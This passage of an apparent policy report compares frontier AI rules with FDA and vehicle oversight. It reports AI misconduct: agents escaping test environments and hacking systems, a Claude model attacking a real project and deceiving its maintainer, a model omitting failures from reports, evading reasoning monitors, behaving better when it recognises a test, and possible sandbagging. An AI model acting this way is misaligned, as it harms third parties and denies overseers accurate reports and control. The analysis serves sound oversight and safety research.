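Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, training and data, the reasons for the main design choices, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. A European device maker that builds on a general-purpose model is therefore legally entitled to some of the information that FDA hopes developers will provide voluntarily.

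As with vehicles, the reasons for a design don't explain a particular output. A developer may know that it trained a model to produce answers people rate as helpful, but not why the model told one user that a dangerous plan was brilliant.

Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act requires test results and incident reports, but not a safety argument in any particular form.

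The code of practice of July 2025 supplies much of the detail. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a developer to show compliance. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. A developer might argue, for example, that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon because it failed a set of laboratory problems. That argument would no longer hold if someone found a prompt that let the model solve them. The report is close to a safety case, though the code does not require developers to break the argument into separate claims as a vehicle maker would.

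The code also contains the rule that comes closest to requiring developers to explain an output. After a serious incident, the developer must analyse the root cause, describing the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, such as the user's inputs or a failed safeguard. Like a vehicle maker reporting a missed detection, a developer could give a shallow answer, identifying the prompt and the filter that failed to stop it without finding out why the model complied.

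Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, restricting their sale, and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models matters most for explanation, because the Commission doesn't have to accept the developer's account. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

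### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets, as the FDA does from its summaries, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

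Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only a short, plain statement of what happened and why it qualifies. Unlike the European code, the law does not require the report to give a root cause.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to apply from January 1, 2027. Its incident reporting rules differ from California's mainly in their 72-hour deadline, which leaves a company little time to find out why a model did something.

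The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could check that a company ran the tests it promised, but whether anyone will ask why a model failed a test depends on standards that have not been published.

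| Rule | Legal force in December 2026 | Test results | Safety argument | Incident report | Why the model behaves as it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Yes | Risk assessment in no set form | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes, with root cause | Only for serious incidents, and only in part |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Summaries | General framework | Yes | No |
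| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Similar to California | Similar to California | Yes | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not among the dated commitments | Internal controls, with outside auditors | Not among the dated commitments | No |

### What a system card contains

Developers often publish more about a new model than these laws require, in a document called a system card. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example.

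Most of what OpenAI reported about the model's conduct is test results. Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A user who asked for an analysis of twelve spreadsheets might receive a confident analysis that covers only eleven and doesn't mention the omission. Users can learn from the result that this can happen, but not why the new model does it more often.

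OpenAI also studied Astra's written reasoning. Models like Astra write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor, usually another AI model, can check these steps for signs of misconduct, such as a note that the quickest way to pass a test is to edit it. Researchers dispute whether the steps are accurate, and even accurate steps help only if the monitor can interpret them. OpenAI reported, in passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that Astra was better at evading these monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. The second finding casts some doubt on the good results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work.

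Reading the model's notes cannot settle that doubt, since a model may recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic tried to look inside the model instead, in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That card dates from September 2025 and describes a much older model, but it shows clearly what interpretability research can add:

1. Researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with fake or suspicious situations.
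2. They suppressed those patterns while the model worked through tests of its conduct.
3. They compared its behaviour with and without the change.

In some of the tests, the model misbehaved moderately more often when the researchers suppressed the patterns, so recognising a test had probably improved its behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a heat map or a list of contributions, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But it explains only a tendency across many tests, and the researchers may have suppressed other things along with the recognition.

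The Sonnet 4.5 card is well over 100 pages long, while FDA's public summary for UpDoc is six. But FDA reviewed UpDoc's submission before sale and could have refused it. No regulator had to approve Anthropic's card or the model, and Anthropic chose which experiments to run and report.

### Explaining an incident by replaying it

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. In October, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*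 (2026), which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

An obvious explanation is that the model took the project for part of the exercise. The institute could test this because a conversation with a model, unlike a crash, is easy to repeat. It reran the scenario but told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, it should have attacked less often, but it didn't. The model might also not have seen the attack as harmful, but when the institute asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

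A single replay would prove very little, because a model can respond differently to the same situation. Suppose it attacks in 40 of 100 replays of the original scenario and in 38 of 100 replays with the new information. Chance could easily produce that difference. With 100 replays of each version, the attack rate would have to fall by about 14 percentage points before researchers could be reasonably confident that the information had an effect.

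The method is better at ruling out explanations than at finding the right one. The institute's result makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but the model may not have believed what it was told about the target. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario and said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or only better at recognising the scenario as a test. Suppressing the internal signs of recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be one way to distinguish these explanations.

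Neither organisation was a neutral investigator, because Anthropic had built the model and the institute had designed the test and left the connection open. But two accounts of the same event are harder to distort than one, as California's regulators found when they compared what Cruise had told different agencies.

The laws would probably not have required either account. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that injure someone, and its clause on deception concerns a model that deceives its own developer. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. Similarly, most crash reporting rules would not cover a driverless car that swerved onto a pavement and missed everyone, although its maker could learn as much from investigating the swerve as if someone had been hit.

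## Whether medical and vehicle requirements can be applied to frontier models

None of the frontier laws discussed so far requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. The FDA and Europe's vehicle authorities, by contrast, can keep a product off the market until its maker gives them the evidence they want. Some researchers would give a regulator the same power over frontier models. Others want developers to write safety cases, as makers of driverless vehicles will have to. Whether either idea would work depends on how closely a general-purpose model resembles a medical device or a vehicle.

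### Approval before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compares foundation models with the devices in the FDA's highest-risk class. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and concluded that the models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and possibly as dangerous. It recommends that developers notify a regulator of large training runs, document their data, submit to outside audits, and prove that a model is safe before they sell it. Requiring approval before sale would shift the burden of proof to developers, because at present outsiders usually have to show that a model has done harm.

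The institute acknowledges that compliance could cost so much that only large companies could afford it, and that the regulator might depend on those same companies for expertise. It also acknowledges that the FDA judges a device in a narrow setting, where people broadly agree on how it could hurt someone, and that there is no such agreement yet for foundation models. If criminals use a model to write phishing software, the danger may have arisen when the developer trained the model to write code, when it released the model, or when another company built a product on it.

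The institute proposes starting with light approval requirements and extensive disclosure, then tightening the requirements as the regulator learns. FDA developed in a similar way. It gained the power to review drugs before sale in 1938, after an untested solvent had killed more than 100 people, and Congress waited until 1962 to require substantial evidence that drugs work. But the public may take even light approval as a sign that officials understood the model.

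AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more sceptical about approving the models themselves. It finds that FDA's approach works best for finished applications but raises "potentially intractable" problems for base models, because a regulator would have to identify the possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide because it addresses risks that spread through a whole system. The institute takes no position on whether the US needs a new AI agency.

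It does argue that developers would put more money into understanding their models if approval depended on it, just as drug companies learned much of what they know about their products because FDA would not let them sell without evidence. But FDA's record with AI devices suggests that an approval system produces the kind of knowledge the regulator asks for. The agency asked mainly for test results, so makers mainly supplied those.

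In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write that an approval system needs a regulator that can identify the product and the company, measure the risks, make sure the company does the tests, and stop unapproved activity. Frontier AI partly meets these conditions. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could probably detect it. But a customer can change a model's behaviour by training it further, and the regulator would have to decide when the altered version counts as a new product. Carpenter and Ezell stress that they have not shown approval to be impossible, and that better tests could remove some of the obstacles.

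They also report that five years after FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A regulator that approves a model on condition of later research should therefore expect to lose much of its influence once the model is released.

### Safety cases for models

In a safety case, the developer has to state its claims, so the regulator doesn't need a complete list of tests in advance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute helped to write a template for making this argument about hacking, which it describes in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software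 project in July 2026, developers of the strongest models would find that argument hard to make. They would have to argue instead that their safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm.

Some safety engineers think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not just because it passed its tests. The safety cases AI researchers have sketched mostly begin when the model is finished. They focus on whether anyone can find a dangerous behaviour, and include little about whether the developer chose the training data and methods to prevent it. One published example gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting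 the evidence to the claim.

Other critics doubt that safety cases are useful at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that they have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers can stop testing as soon as they have one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, and that engineers begin it before the system exists and keep revising it until the system is retired. Safety engineers already use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what a company has decided to do.

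This reply describes good practice, but a hurried developer would still have an incentive to write whatever argument permits the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors review a company's safety cases together with the raw results of its evaluations, which would make it harder for the company to leave out a test with unfavorable results. Few auditors are qualified so far, though the paper notes that demand for product testing eventually produced competent laboratories.

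### How closely a model resembles a device or a car

Missy Cummings, an engineer whose work on automation bias the FDA cites, advised the US road safety agency NHTSA. In 2023, she drew lessons for AI in general in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that automation moves human error from driving to writing software, that AI fails in ways nobody predicts, and that models go out of date. For example, a Cruise car hit an articulated bus because its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear would be. She also warned of failures that affect a whole city at once, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and blocked traffic.

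Cummings wants regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits accordingly, and she rejects a ban or a pause. Her claim that such systems cannot cope with uncertainty now looks too sweeping, given how rarely Waymo's cars are involved in injury crashes. Her warning about unpredicted failures remains more convincing. Her main recommendation is hard to apply to a language model, which has no obvious operating boundaries.

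IDx could test its retinal software on diabetic patients in primary care because clinics would use it there. A driverless car's maker likewise designs it for particular roads and conditions, called its operational design domain. A general-purpose model may both answer a question about insulin and write a company's payroll software, so no single group of test cases represents its use. Regulators can avoid this problem by judging each product built on the model, as FDA does, but they would still miss someone who uses an ordinary chatbot to plan an attack.

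For such dangers, a developer could define the scope by the harm instead of the use. It might claim that the model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, whatever the novice asks. An evaluator can test that claim, but this approach covers only the harms somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare the approach with the stress tests banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

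Catastrophic harm from frontier models is also hard to measure. Researchers can count the cases of disease a retinal device misses, and fleet operators can count crashes, but evaluators can't count catastrophes that haven't happened. They have to measure a precursor, such as whether novices do better at laboratory tasks with the model than without it, and then judge how much this adds to the danger. Researchers can count more common failures, such as wrong medical advice, in a trial much as they would for a device.

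Test results are also harder to generalize from when someone is trying to make the system fail. If a car detects 3,000 typical pedestrians in a row, an assessor can estimate how often it will miss one, because pedestrians don't search for the car's blind spots. An assessor can't make a similar estimate for a model that refuses 3,000 dangerous requests, because attackers will look for a request that works and then share it.

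A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better during it, whereas a scanner works the same way in a trial as in a hospital. Vehicle regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Europe later added tests on the road. A language model may behave differently under test without any deliberate instruction for an investigator to find. Models can also sometimes evade monitoring systems.

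A model's failures are easier to investigate than a car's because they can be replayed. But a faulty model can be harder to withdraw, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded the way a carmaker can recall cars.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a "chain of thought". Retinal cameras and driverless cars produce nothing comparable. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is not enough as an output explanation without further checks, though a regulator might be tempted to accept it as one. The paper defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causes that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. A faithful explanation need not report every internal calculation.

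Researchers often assume that the text meets this standard. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. The main claims depended on the reasoning being faithful in 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should include it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

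*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. A regulator therefore could not assume that one developer's results apply to another developer's model.

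The figures depend partly on the classification method, because three automatic methods gave rates for the same cases that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A doctor who read only the answer would therefore usually not learn that a colleague's suggestion in the patient's notes had changed it.

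Hint tests are artificial, and some researchers think they exaggerate the problem. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning without hints. They took solutions to mathematics problems, cut off the reasoning after each step, and had the model continue from there 50 times. They counted a step as important if it clearly changed how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark made no difference, but the second led it to a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

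The two remarks look equally important in the text. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, and the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but scored far below what the data allowed. A model trained for the task did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on correct ones. The experiments used small models, and the measure gives a score close to zero to any step a model would almost always write, even when the answer depends on it.

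A further difficulty is that a model's written reasoning can continue after the model has settled on an answer internally. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that this often happened when nine downloadable models were tested on seven sets of problems. Someone who reads the later steps as the reasons for the answer would be mistaken.

These findings support using written reasoning to discover problems, but not to rule them out. A written plan to cheat gives an investigator a strong lead, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model did not cheat.

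### What interpretability methods can verify

Researchers can sometimes check a model's account of its reasoning against its internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found that it also relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums, which the model's account left out. In another case, they showed that a model had worked backwards from an answer in the prompt and invented the arithmetic to reach it.

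Catching a false account in a chosen example is easier than explaining behaviour in general. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help anyone predict what it will do. They began with odd behaviour in ordinary use, such as Gemma-3-27B misstating the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI investigator found that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

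The researchers then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three interpretability tools, but none of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied in detail. The descriptions the tools produced usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the one tool the researchers checked, only 0.6% of the cases with a real effect included a plain statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

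The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which investigators had to find a hidden habit that researchers had trained into a model. Naturally occurring behaviour may be harder to explain because its causes are more varied. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed the tools only to read the model's activity, so their result isn't evidence against experiments that change it, such as Anthropic's, which suppressed the signs that a model had recognised a test.

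Editing prompts was the cheapest part of the study, at about one to two dollars for a full investigation, and it may be the most useful part for a regulator. An authority that wants to know why a model gave a bad answer could require the developer to change the suspected cause and report the result before asking the developer to explain the model's internals.

### A worked example: dangerous biological help

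Suppose a regulator asks a developer to show that its chatbot will not give a novice dangerous help with a biological weapon. The developer could supply all five kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What it would contain | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Output explanation | The reasoning behind one refusal, with experiments showing which changes of wording reverse it | That the model refuses requests nobody has tried |
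| Basis information | For companies building on the model: the topics and languages tested, the failure rates, and the safeguards they must keep switched on | That a version altered by a customer is still safe |
| Public summary | The test methods, the overall results and who ran the tests | That the tests were hard enough, since the questions themselves stay secret |
| Safety case | A claim about the remaining risk, with arguments, evidence and conditions | That the assumptions about attackers are right |
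| Event record | Conversations, the version of the model and the decisions of its filters | What a user did with an answer, or with a copy of the model on a private computer |

FDA removes trade secrets from the public summaries for medical devices. A frontier model developer would also have a safety reason to withhold details from its public summary, because a list of the questions the model failed on would help an attacker. Outsiders would then depend even more on someone with access to the full results.

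The developer could make either of two safety cases, one of which is that the model lacks the ability. As evidence, the developer might cite a trial in which novices using the model did no better at harmless laboratory tasks than novices using a search engine. The regulator should ask whether the novices had enough time and training to use the model as effectively as possible, and whether the model deliberately underperformed because it recognised that it was being tested.

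If the model does have the ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example in which testers act as attackers and measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then models how many real attackers that effort would deter, and compares the resulting risk with a limit fixed in advance.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse the chatbot, and that without safeguards it would raise each one's chance of a successful attack by 1 in 10,000. The chatbot would then add 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. The testers need 20 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that this would make 95% of attackers give up. That lowers the risk to 0.005 attacks a year, or one every 200 years, so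 the model would pass if the limit were one every 100 years.

If someone publishes a prompt that gets past the safeguards in minutes, and only 20% of attackers give up, the risk rises to 0.08 attacks a year, or one every twelve and a half years. The safety case then fails, although the model hasn't changed. AISI therefore suggests that developers keep measuring the risk after release, for example by paying people who find ways around the safeguards, so they can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access in time.

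The regulator could check the 20 hours by hiring its own testers, but it could not check the 95% estimate in the same way, because nobody can run a trial on people who want to make biological weapons. It could ask how the conclusion changes if the estimate is wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk stays within the limit only if at least 90% of attackers give up.
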